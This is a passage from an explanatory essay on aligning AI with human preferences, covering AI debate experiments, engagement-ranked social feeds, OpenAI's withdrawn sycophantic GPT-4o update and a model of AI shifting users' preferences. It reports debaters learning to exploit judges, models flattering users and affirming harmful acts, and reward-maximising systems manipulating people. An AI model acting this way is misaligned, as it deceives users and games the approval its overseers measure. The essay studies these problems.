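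Irving and Askell conjectured that debate amplifies a judge's existing tendencies. It would help a biased judge who is willing to change when someone points out the bias, but hurt one who enjoys hearing the bias confirmed, because the debaters would learn to confirm it. If so, debate helps judges above some threshold of ability and harms the judgment of those below it. They called this "only intuition" and did not know which side most people fall on. They hoped that researchers could find or train "superjudges", as the psychologist Philip Tetlock had found amateurs who forecast world events better than many professionals.

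### What the experiments found

The first results were discouraging. OpenAI ran human debates in 2020, and *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that dishonest debaters could win in two ways. They could use an ambiguous phrase and decide later what it meant, or they could build an argument so long that nobody could find its flaw. OpenAI's researchers proposed a form of cross-examination to deal with the ambiguity, but AISI notes that more recent human experiments haven't used it.

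Other early results depended on what the debaters knew. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews them. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues let the debaters read a text that the judges could not see, and the judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser.

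Two recent studies used AI debaters and judges who already had opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed factual claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. They gave a first answer, questioned either two copies of GPT-4o arguing opposite sides or one copy arguing for a randomly assigned side, and then answered again. Each format produced 448 usable sessions.

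Carro and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 and topics that few people know much about, such as mirror life. They recruited 507 people across five versions of the experiment, and each person judged only one case. About half began with a false belief about the general topic. In one version, the judges read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic, to test whether the correction would carry over.

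| Study | Help the judges had | Correct before | Correct after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream views | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| | Single adviser | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Rahman and colleagues, sceptical views | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| | Single adviser | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| | Debate, then a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
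| | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate improved accuracy in both studies. For sceptical judges, though, its advantage over a single adviser was not statistically significant. The carry-over to related questions was not significant either, because 58.4% accuracy was too close to the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy in the main debate condition was also not far above 50%, at 57.6%. Judges in that condition started at 41.3%, so they would have reached 50% if the debate had only made them abandon their first answers and guess. About half of the gain could therefore come from doubt rather than from learning the truth.

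The single adviser is also a weak comparison for debate, because it argued for the wrong answer about half the time. In Rahman and colleagues' sessions, an adviser arguing for the right answer persuaded 75% of the judges who had started out wrong, and an adviser arguing for the wrong answer persuaded 51% of those who had started out right. A real chatbot is probably right more than half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people made judgments with help from an AI they knew was correct most of the time, and further assistance that helped them was difficult to provide. Debate would have to do better than that kind of adviser to be worth using.

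A more serious limitation is that neither study trained its debaters to win. Irving and Askell wanted to know whether honesty is the winning strategy, and a model that has practised lying to human judges should be more dangerous than one merely told to defend a false claim. Carro and colleagues cite 2026 work that did train debaters, with a weaker AI as judge. Accuracy on mathematical problems rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

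These experiments give the threshold conjecture little support so far. The mainstream and sceptical judges gained about the same from debate. In the later study, people who started out less confident gained about four points more than confident ones, but the difference could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also tried AI judges, and whether debate helped them did not depend consistently on their ability. Debate lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, from 72% to 48%, as the conjecture would predict. But of two models that started at about 85%, GPT-5.2 rose to 90% and Claude Sonnet 4 fell to 79%, though the fall was not quite statistically significant. Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that the gap between judge and debaters matters more than the judge's ability alone.

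Researchers can still get more accurate verdicts from imperfect judges by combining them. When Carro and colleagues took a majority vote, accuracy after debate was 62.5%, and giving confident judges more weight raised it to 65.3%. Having the judges discuss the question first did not improve accuracy.

### The better-informed self

The experimenters knew the factual answers to all of these questions. Nobody knows what the resigning user would want after unlimited reflection, so an experimenter could not mark a judge right or wrong about it. Whether debate is a good way to find out depends on what would count as an answer, and philosophers had proposed several accounts of that long before these experiments.

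Richard Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) concerns the desires a person already has. Brandt calls a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly brings all the relevant information to mind. For example, someone who wants to leave a job because they believe a friend's firm is hiring may lose that desire once they take in that the firm isn't hiring, but the desire may survive if they want to leave because they dislike the work.

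Peter Railton saw that a fully informed person can want different things from what would help the real one. A traveller who knew every street would not want the map that the real traveller needs. In *Moral Realism* (1986) he asks what the informed self would want the actual self to want. His example is Lonnie, who feels ill in a foreign country and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. A Lonnie who knew this would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. Likewise, a well-informed version of the resigning user would know whether the friend's firm was hiring, and might want the real user, who doesn't know, to ring the friend before sending anything.

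Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, applied the idea to humanity as a whole. His *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) starts with someone choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The person chooses box A because they guess the diamond is there, but it is in box B. In a sense they want box B, and Yudkowsky calls this kind of wanting their volition. He proposes that a very powerful AI should work out what people would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had matured further together. It should act only where those wishes agree.

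This goes well beyond correcting mistakes about diamonds. People who become more like the person they wish to be may give up some of their present desires, and Yudkowsky wanted to allow for that. If a slaveholding society had built an AI to enforce its current values, slavery might have become permanent.

Yudkowsky also named some ways the extrapolation could fail. "Muddle" is contradiction within a person's extrapolated wishes. "Spread" is unpredictability, where the same person could end up with quite different wishes. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. Where muddle or spread is large, the AI should hold back. Irving and Askell expect people to keep disagreeing even after ideal reflection, and similarly suggest that an AI facing such a disagreement should choose something reasonable on every view or wait. They admit that waiting isn't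 always possible, for instance when a car's brakes fail and the driver has to swerve one way or the other.

### Is there anyone in there?

The economist Robert Sugden thinks it is a mistake to treat biases as a layer of error around a person's true preferences, as many economists who study biases do. On their view, removing the errors would uncover the preferences. Irving and Askell quote Sugden's reply that a human being is not a "neoclassically rational entity" inside "an error-prone psychological shell".

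*Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), by Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden, considers a cafeteria customer who takes cake or fruit, whichever is at the front of the counter. Suppose the customer had perfect attention, memory and reasoning. They would know that the display affects what they feel like eating, but they would still feel like eating whatever is at the front. They haven't made an error of logic or got a fact wrong, so correcting errors can't reveal whether they "really" prefer cake.

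Armstrong and Mindermann argued that a machine can't tell from a person's behaviour which preferences the person has. Sugden's objection goes further, since he thinks there may be no preference to find. An assistance game assumes that the person has a payoff and knows it. If Sugden is right, that assumption is false for some choices, however much the machine learns.

His objection matters for debate because presentation affects how people judge arguments as well as desserts. The psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn showed in 1992 that the order in which people receive evidence can change what they conclude from it. Carro and colleagues had their debaters write at the same time, because earlier work had found that a judge can favour whoever speaks second. They also made a second version of each debate with the order of the arguments swapped. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*,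 Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues add that people change their preference between two options when a third, irrelevant one appears. They conclude that human values are not a fixed target, because they depend on context and change over time.

On a factual question, researchers can present the arguments in both orders and check which verdict is true. But suppose a judge chooses Bali when the case for Bali comes last and Alaska when the case for Alaska comes last. Averaging the verdicts gives a tie, but that doesn't show that the judge values the two holidays equally. More reflection may not help, because even someone with unlimited time has to hear the arguments in some order, and whatever convinces them early on will affect how they hear the rest. Two ideal versions of the same user, starting from the same evening, could disagree about the job. In Yudkowsky's terms, this would be a large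 spread, and an AI that followed his rule might hold back on many of the questions people most want help with.

### Whether partial correction is enough

Irving and Askell accept much of this. They say it is unclear whether reflective equilibrium is well defined for humans, but they don't think debate requires it to be. Two debaters can try to convince a judge who relies on intuition and emotion. Researchers may also be able to show that one way of running a debate is reliably better than another without showing that either reaches the ideal.

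This seems right where a choice rests on a mistake. Lonnie needs one fact about milk, and he would be better off knowing it whether or not he has a complete set of ideal preferences. The passport in the holiday debate is a similar case. It is harder to say what "better" means for choices like the one in the cafeteria, because there is no right answer that a better method would get closer to.

Irving and Askell suggest a test that covers some of these cases. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with around 5,000 résumés, some with white-sounding names and others with African American-sounding names. The name alone changed how likely employers were to reply. Nobody knows which applicants deserved a reply, but most people agree that the name should have made no difference. If judges relied on the name less after a debate, that would count as progress, even if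 researchers still didn't know who deserved a reply. The test does require researchers to decide first that names shouldn't count, which is an ethical decision, though an easy one. They have no such agreement to rely on when deciding whether the resigning user's anger should count.

The experiments also show that hearing from one adviser can make judges less accurate than hearing no argument at all. Judges with mainstream views lost 7.5 points of accuracy after hearing from one adviser, while those who heard both sides gained 6.9. Partial correction is therefore better than none only if the method tends to correct more errors than it introduces, and someone has to check that for each kind of question.

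Researchers disagree about who should do the checking. Irving and Askell asked for help from many fields, including psychology, economics, political science, neuroscience and law, and OpenAI announced that it was hiring. *Social scientists interested in AI safety should consider doing direct technical AI safety research*, a forum post by a computational cognitive scientist, argues that many readers took the title of Irving and Askell's paper too literally. On this reading, the paper described a job for a few quantitative researchers with doctorates who can program and run experiments on people. There would be perhaps two openings a year at most, and none would suit an economist with a master's degree who had never programmed. *AI alignment is a human problem*, which Irving later co-wrote with Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, makes the much broader claim that the cognitive and social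 sciences have a major part to play at every stage of training and oversight.

The forum post is mainly about jobs and the later paper is about knowledge, so both could be right. But how many disciplines to invite also depends on whether Sugden's objection is right. If people have settled preferences that bias obscures, the main task is to measure how often judges get the right answer, and a small group of experimental psychologists could do much of it. If they don't, researchers also have to work out what would make one answer better than another, so it makes sense to invite anthropologists and philosophers, as Voudouris and colleagues do.

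## Twitter's ranking algorithm: clicks against stated preferences

Debate is meant to improve the answers people give when asked what they want, but social media companies mostly don't ask. Their ranking algorithms choose among far more posts than a user could read, mainly by predicting which ones the user will click on, like, share or linger over. Researchers call this engagement-based ranking. In April 2023, the algorithm at Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, including replying to it and staying on it for at least two minutes.

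Suppose a platform counts one reply as worth ten likes. A friend's holiday photo has a 20% chance of getting a like from a user and a 1% chance of getting a reply, so it scores 0.2 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.3. An infuriating political post has a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.45 and appears first. Ranking this way makes sense if people engage with what they want to see, which is the economist's assumption of revealed preference applied to online behavior.

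### An audit of Twitter

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption without Twitter's involvement. Over two weeks in February 2023, they recruited 806 American adults through an online platform for paid studies. Participants had to use Twitter at least a few times a week and follow at least 50 accounts. Some took part more than once, and together they completed 1,730 surveys.

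Each participant installed a browser extension that covered the page while it copied the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm had picked for them. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts the participant followed. They compared the two feeds to isolate the algorithm's effect, because someone who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets under any ranking.

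Participants then rated the tweets from both feeds in a random order. They judged how angry, anxious, sad or happy each author seemed and how the tweet made them feel. If a tweet was political, they also judged which way it leaned, whether it was hostile to the other side, and whether it made them think better or worse of people on the left and right. For each tweet, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it, which the researchers scored as 1 for yes, 0 for indifferent and −1 for no.

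| | Chronological feed | Engagement feed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Political tweets expressing anger | 52% | 62% |
| Political tweets hostile to the author's opponents | 38% | 46% |
| Political tweets from the reader's own side | 48% | 50% |
| Political tweets from the other side | 11% | 16% |
| Wanted to see such tweets, all tweets (−1 to 1) | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Wanted to see such tweets, political tweets (−1 to 1) | 0.52 | 0.47 |

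The percentages come from an earlier version of the study, in which Milli and colleagues also report that the algorithm showed people more tweets from their opponents than the chronological feed did, so it did not confine them to their own side. But the tweets it picked made readers angrier by 0.27 standard deviations and made them feel worse about the other side by 0.17. (A standard deviation measures how much participants typically differ from one another.) The researchers had predicted that readers would feel happier and less angry, sad and anxious, because a platform benefits when people come back. Readers did feel slightly happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious.

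Twitter's own experiments found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement feed, so a company that looked only at behaviour would conclude that users prefer it. When Milli and colleagues asked, participants barely preferred the engagement feed's tweets overall and liked its political tweets less than the chronological feed's. The difference for political tweets was small, and people still wanted most of what either feed showed them. Engagement therefore seems to be a tolerable guide to what people say they want in general, but a worse one for political tweets.

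The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats (56% against 43%) than Twitter users in a national survey. The study also measured reactions to individual tweets, which may not lead to lasting changes in attitude.

### Ranking by what people say they want

The researchers then built a third feed from the ten tweets each participant most wanted to see out of the twenty or so they had rated, breaking ties at random. This feed had less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement feed, and readers felt happier.

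As a side effect, ranking by stated preferences made the feed more one-sided. Almost all of the drop in partisan tweets came from removing the other side's tweets, and almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between this feed and the engagement feed.

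Amanda Agan and colleagues found that Facebook showed people more posts by members of their own race or religion when it ranked by engagement than when it ranked by stated preference, a sign that people may be fairer when they stop to think. Milli and colleagues suggest that political loyalty is different because people may endorse it on reflection. If they are right, asking people what they want won't remove the bias toward their own political side.

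It did help to break ties between equally rated tweets by putting the less hostile one first instead of choosing at random. The feed then satisfied users' stated preferences just as well, greatly reduced hostile content and no longer increased users' exposure to their own side. A platform would also have far more than twenty tweets to choose from, possibly including polite ones from opponents that users would be glad to read.

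### Why people keep scrolling

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) suggest how people can spend more time on something that does them less good. They imagine a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping the host will take it away.

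The model divides a user into two systems. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item in front of it. If the item tempts system 1, the user goes on to the next one automatically. Otherwise, the reflective system 2 decides whether to stay. System 2 also decides whether to open the app, knowing what system 1 is like. Only system 2's gains count as the user's utility.

Four quantities determine what happens:

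- *p* is the chance that an item tempts system 1 into another one. The authors call this "moreishness".
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that system 2 still has something to gain from the next.
- *v* is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still gaining.
- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could have done in the time an item takes.

A visit has two phases. In the first, system 2 gains *v* − *W* per item, for an average of 1/(1 − *q*) items. In the second, system 2 has had enough, but the user can't leave until an item fails to tempt system 1. That takes another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each costs the user *W*. So for anyone who opens the app:

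expected items = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected utility = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Suppose *v* = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8, so the user wants five items on average and gains 1 from each. The platform now makes its items more tempting without making them more valuable.

| Chance that an item tempts (*p*) | Items per visit | User's utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
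| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

As *p* rises from 0 to 0.8, time on the platform nearly doubles and the user loses most of the benefit. Time peaks at *p* = 5/6, where the user looks at ten items and gains nothing overall. Beyond that point a visit would leave the user worse off, so system 2 stops opening the app and the company sees engagement collapse. At 0.9, for example, a visit would last 14 items and lower the user's utility by 4. Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that if temptation is the only thing that varies, the level that maximises time spent leaves the user with a utility of zero.

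Now suppose the platform leaves *p* at 0 and raises *q* to 0.9, so that people stay interested for longer. The user again looks at ten items, but the utility is 10. A company that records only how long people stay can't distinguish this case from the one where they gain nothing.

Temptation isn't always bad for the user. If an item's value rose with how tempting it was, so that *v* = 2 + *p*, utility would be 6.5 at *p* = 0.5, up from 5 with no temptation. Utility would start to fall once *p* passed about 0.55.

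Most platforms earn their money from advertising, which rewards them for keeping people on the site (ProMarket, *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media*, 2025). But the company in Kleinberg and colleagues' model wants only to make its users happy. It fails because it treats time spent as a measure of happiness, and it would need better information to succeed.

The model equates a person's actual preferences with those of system 2, which is a disputed assumption. Someone who enjoys an aimless hour online might not agree that the part of them that disapproves reflects what they really want. Sugden makes a similar complaint about economists who look for a rational agent inside the human being.

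### Asking instead of watching

The obvious remedy is to ask people what they want and rank by their answers, but a platform can't do this for every post, and few users volunteer the information by pressing a "do not recommend" button. Milli and colleagues could ask because they paid participants $10 for about half an hour of rating tweets. Kleinberg and colleagues report that platforms have orders of magnitude more engagement data than survey data.

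Survey answers can also be less honest than clicks. Someone may say they want more science reporting because it sounds good, then scroll past it every time. In that case the clicks are better evidence of what they want. But the person may instead mean what they said and keep failing to follow through, and, as Armstrong and Mindermann argued, we can't tell which is true from behaviour alone.

A survey about single tweets would also miss some regret, because a guest can truthfully say they want each chip and still regret eating the whole bowl. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how much time they wanted to spend and comparing the answer with how much they spent. In the third row of the table, the user wanted five items and looked at nine. The number of extra items, four, equals *p*/(1 − *p*), so the company could work out that *p* is 0.8. But the company shouldn't simply minimise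 regretted time, because a user who never opens the app has no regretted time either.

A company could use a small survey to learn how to interpret its large set of click data. If satisfaction rises with the length of a visit and then falls, the content is probably valuable but hard to put down. In 2021, Smitha Milli and two other researchers built a model that interprets each kind of engagement consistently with users' stated preferences. Such a model would still inherit any flaws in the survey answers, including people's preference for their own side. Chatbot companies have a similar problem with the thumbs-up button, which also records a quick reaction.

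The company could also add reminders to take a break, which Kleinberg and colleagues treat as dull items that tempt nobody. Suppose each item in the feed has a 10% chance of being a reminder, and that reminders have no value and don't affect whether the user has had enough. When *p* is 0.8, the reminders shorten the average visit from 9 items to about 8.1 and raise utility from 1 to about 1.9. When *p* is 0, they lower utility from 5 to about 4.4. So the company would still need to know how tempting its content is before it could tell whether reminders would help.

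### Feeds ranked by other criteria

Several recent experiments re-ranked real feeds according to what the posts contain. Most measured affective polarisation, which is hostility towards supporters of the other party, often by asking people to rate how warmly they feel towards each party's supporters from 0 to 100.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues studied 1,256 X users during the 2024 American election campaign (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025). A language model checked political posts for eight features, including partisan animosity and support for political violence, and flagged posts with at least four of them. For a week, a browser extension moved flagged posts down the feed for some participants and inserted extra ones for others.

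In the first experiment, people who saw fewer flagged posts ended up 2.1 points warmer towards the other party than a control group with an unaltered feed. In the second, people who saw more ended up 2.5 points cooler than their control group. In surveys inside the feed, anger fell by about 5 points out of 100 in the first experiment and rose by about as much in the second, but the researchers found no significant effect on emotions after the week ended. They also found no significant change in likes, reposts or time spent, though a larger study might have detected a small one.

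*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and longer test, with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months. It compared each platform's usual ranking with five alternatives. Two of these ranked posts higher if they showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of them also ranked insults and outrage lower. A third replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both Democrats and Republicans, a fourth showed posts that broke political stereotypes, and a fifth added news from 95 credible sources.

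On average, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 points. That is about as much as the gap grows in two and a half years in the United States, on average, but part of the change came from people feeling less warm towards their own party. The researchers found no effect on wellbeing or, surprisingly, on knowledge of the news. Daily time on desktop computers fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, and rose by about 19 on X. The rise on X suggests that its usual ranking did not maximise time spent, so a company may be able to improve a feed without losing engagement.

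Participants also reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations. The ranking with added news produced one of the largest reductions in polarisation, 0.044 standard deviations, but worsened users' experience the most, by 0.068. Moving insults down and constructive posts up reduced polarisation almost as much, by 0.042, without significantly worsening users' experience. Stray and colleagues don't know why the added news bothered people, but they point out that news is often upsetting and may have displaced posts people valued.

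Northwestern University (2026) describes a two-month experiment, covering about 20 million posts, that tested a different feed design with a similar aim. The feed reduced the influence of people who post constantly, and made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. Participants saw less toxic content and enjoyed the platform as much as before.

### Overriding what people click

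Critics can accuse a company of paternalism if it ranks by anything other than engagement. They can argue that users have shown what they want and the company has decided they should see something else.

This charge is weak when the company acts on a wish the user has expressed, just as a host who moves the chips because a guest asked isn't overruling the guest. It is stronger against the feed with added news, because participants had not asked for the news and liked their feeds slightly less with it. A company could still defend that feed by arguing that less hostile politics is good for everybody, but it would then be asking users to put up with something for other people's sake, and it couldn't claim to be giving them what they really want.

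Chenyan Jia, who worked on Piccardi and colleagues' *Science* study, told Northeastern University that the team moved posts instead of removing them because "there might be censorship concerns". But few people will see a post that is moved far enough down the feed. About three quarters of the study's participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. They had agreed to take part in an experiment, but if a platform did the same thing, its users might never know there was anything to object to.

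One response is to let users choose the criterion. *Alexandria* (2025) presents a browser extension that re-ranks a person's feed by values they select, and *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes a similar tool with 78 values, including wisdom and usefulness. This answers the charge of paternalism for people who use the tool. Many people would probably never open the settings, so the company would still have to pick a default for them.

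The algorithm influences which accounts people choose to follow, and this weakens the case for treating a chronological feed of those accounts as the most respectful default. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one engaged more, and their opinions moved to the right. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation and immigration, though the study detected no effect on which party they supported.

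Switching the algorithm off did not produce a matching shift back. Gauthier and colleagues say this is partly because users kept following the conservative activists the algorithm had led them to follow. If X gave everyone a chronological feed, many people would still see posts from accounts they had followed because of the algorithm.

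## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: approval against interests

In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It withdrew the new version within days because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it agreed with, flattered or affirmed users more than the facts warranted.

OpenAI later wrote that the new version's answers had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. A reply praising the courage of the user who wants to resign before midnight could have done all three, and the user, being angry, might well have pressed thumbs-up.

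### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules, and whether users like it. The weight the company gives each signal shapes how the model behaves.

The April update combined several changes. Besides the signal from users' ratings, OpenAI had worked on fresher data and on memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on a person's earlier conversations. The company then checked the new version in four ways:

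- Offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on such things as maths, coding and personality, generally looked good.
- Safety evaluations looked mainly for direct harm by malicious users.
- In A/B tests, a small number of ordinary users tried the new version, and they seemed to like it.
- Expert testers talked to the model at length, and some said that it "felt" slightly off.

The testers worried more about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and the company's published rules discourage it, but no test in the launch process measured it. OpenAI had to weigh the testers' unease against the good results, and it launched the update because users in the A/B tests had responded well.

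The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B tests were unlikely to catch the problem. They measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and how much people used the model. Most of these are measures of approval, which the new reward had also trained the model to seek, so a model that won approval through flattery would look like an improvement. The testers who complained about the model's tone turned out to be right, but many companies would have given more weight to two sets of good results than to a vague complaint.

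### What the company knew and what it inferred

OpenAI was less sure of the cause than of its test results, its testers' comments and the model's behaviour after launch. Its "early assessment" was that changes that had each looked beneficial may together have caused sycophancy. It believed the combined changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thought users' ratings had probably amplified the shift, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

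OpenAI's shorter post from a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was less guarded. It said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback", which made answers "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI did not compare versions trained with and without the ratings in either post, so its explanation is plausible but untested in public.

Changes that are harmless separately could be harmful together. Suppose training gives each of two replies to the resigning user a score out of 10. One reply asks whether they have anything lined up, and the other praises them for quitting tonight.

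| | Asks what is lined up | Praises quitting tonight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main reward signal | 6 | 4 |
| Expected user rating | 3 | 8 |
| Score with a 25% weight on ratings | 5.25 | 5 |
| The same, if memory raises the rating for praise to 10 | 5.25 | 5.5 |

With the main signal alone, the question scores much higher than the praise. It still scores slightly higher when ratings count for a quarter of the score. Now suppose memory makes the praise more personal, so that users rate it 10. This would make no difference to training if the reward left out ratings, but with ratings included, the praise scores higher. A company that tested each change separately would see no problem until it combined them.

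OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give testers' impressions more weight, try some models first with volunteers, and let users choose among default personalities, since one default could not suit 500 million weekly users.

OpenAI also said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback. This should help when people come to regret advice they liked at first. OpenAI would learn more from the resigning user's opinion of the reply three weeks later, with the rent due, than from a thumbs-up at the time.

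### What flattering advice does to people

The problem extended beyond one company and one week. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested eleven models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. They gave the models messages in which people described something they had done or might do, and measured how often the replies affirmed it.

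When asked for general advice, people affirmed the action 39% of the time, and the models affirmed it much more often. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 Reddit posts in which people described a quarrel and asked whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases. For a third set of messages, about harmful acts such as lying or forging a signature, the models affirmed the act 47% of the time.

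Cheng and colleagues summarise these results as AI affirming users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This appears to be an average gap in percentage points, because the gap on general advice was 48 points and the three figures, 48, 51 and 47, average about 49. The rates also leave out replies that took no clear side, and on general advice the typical model took a side in only 885 of 3,027.

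The Reddit comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap between models and people. The researchers selected posts where the human verdict went against the poster, which fixed the human rate of siding with the poster at 0%. Any adviser who sometimes disagreed with the forum would have scored higher. Still, the models sided with the poster half the time, which is a lot of disagreement, and the researchers got similar results with judgments from paid online workers.

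They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total, publishing their analysis plans in advance. In the first two, participants imagined being in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model in an eight-turn live chat. Everyone then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

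| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral wording | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real dispute, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The percentages compare people who got affirming replies with people who got critical ones. The live chat was the most realistic of the three experiments and had the smallest effects. On a seven-point scale, participants who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to repair the relationship.

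Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. They trusted the sycophantic model more and were about 13% more inclined to use it again. Many called it "objective" or "fair" when it had only repeated their own view. Its replies were also less likely to mention what the other person might think. Participants thought less of advice when the researchers labelled it as coming from an AI, but the advice influenced them just as much.

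The experiments have limits that matter for a claim about people's interests. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions immediately after the conversation, so nobody knows how many participants later apologised or how long the effect lasted. They also had no neutral group, so the gap could come partly from criticism making people less sure of themselves. They had trouble creating a neutral reply because participants often read one as approval. All the participants were in the United States and fluent in English.

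In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault. Some participants may have been right, and a person who apologises too readily to a bullying relative could be better off feeling surer. This objection is weaker for the imagined disputes, because Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong, but Reddit users may not be good judges of quarrels.

Even with these limits, the experiments show why training on ratings is risky. People gave higher ratings to the replies that made them less willing to apologise, so a company that trained its model to earn high ratings would get more replies like these.

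### Changing the user instead of the answer

A model can get more approval by giving better answers, or by changing users so that they approve of answers they would once have disliked. A company that records only approval can't tell which happened.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, modelled the second possibility. Russell is one of the authors, and the paper takes up a question that his three principles left open, namely what a machine should do when a person's preferences change. At each step, the AI acts and the person values the action according to their current state of mind, which includes their beliefs and emotions as well as their preferences. The action can also change that state of mind for the next step. The total score is

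R_θ(first action) + R_θ(second action) + …

where R_θ is the value the person places on an action when in state of mind θ. The formula is incomplete until someone decides which state of mind to use at each step.

In one of their examples, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first Bob doesn't want to see them and values seeing them at −100, but seeing them once turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values it at +100. Suppose showing him nothing is always worth 0 to him. If the AI shows him conspiracy theories twice, the total depends on whether we use his original values or his new ones.

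| Who judges | First time | Second time | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bob as he was at the start | −100 | −100 | −200 |
| Bob as he is at each step | −100 | +100 | 0 |
| Bob as he is at the end | +100 | +100 | +200 |

If Bob judges each step as it happens, turning him into a conspiracy theorist scores the same as doing nothing over two steps, but +100 over three and +800 over ten. An AI trained to maximise that total would therefore do it whenever it had at least three steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for one-way changes. If a person would be more satisfied on average after the change than they could ever be without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will bring the change about, even if nobody designed it to manipulate people.

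Recommendation systems that count clicks resemble the second row of the table, because each click comes from the person as they are at that moment. Carroll and colleagues compare ordinary RLHF to the third row, since annotators judge an answer after reading it. By then, the answer may have swayed them by flattering them, sounding authoritative or leaving out something they needed to know. The same is true of ChatGPT users who press thumbs-up.

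Cheng and colleagues' results fit this account, because affirming replies both changed what participants believed and earned higher ratings. But they also fit a simpler explanation, that people enjoy agreement and rate it well. The GPT-4o incident doesn't show which explanation is right either, because OpenAI described the model as aiming to please users, which it could do without changing their preferences.

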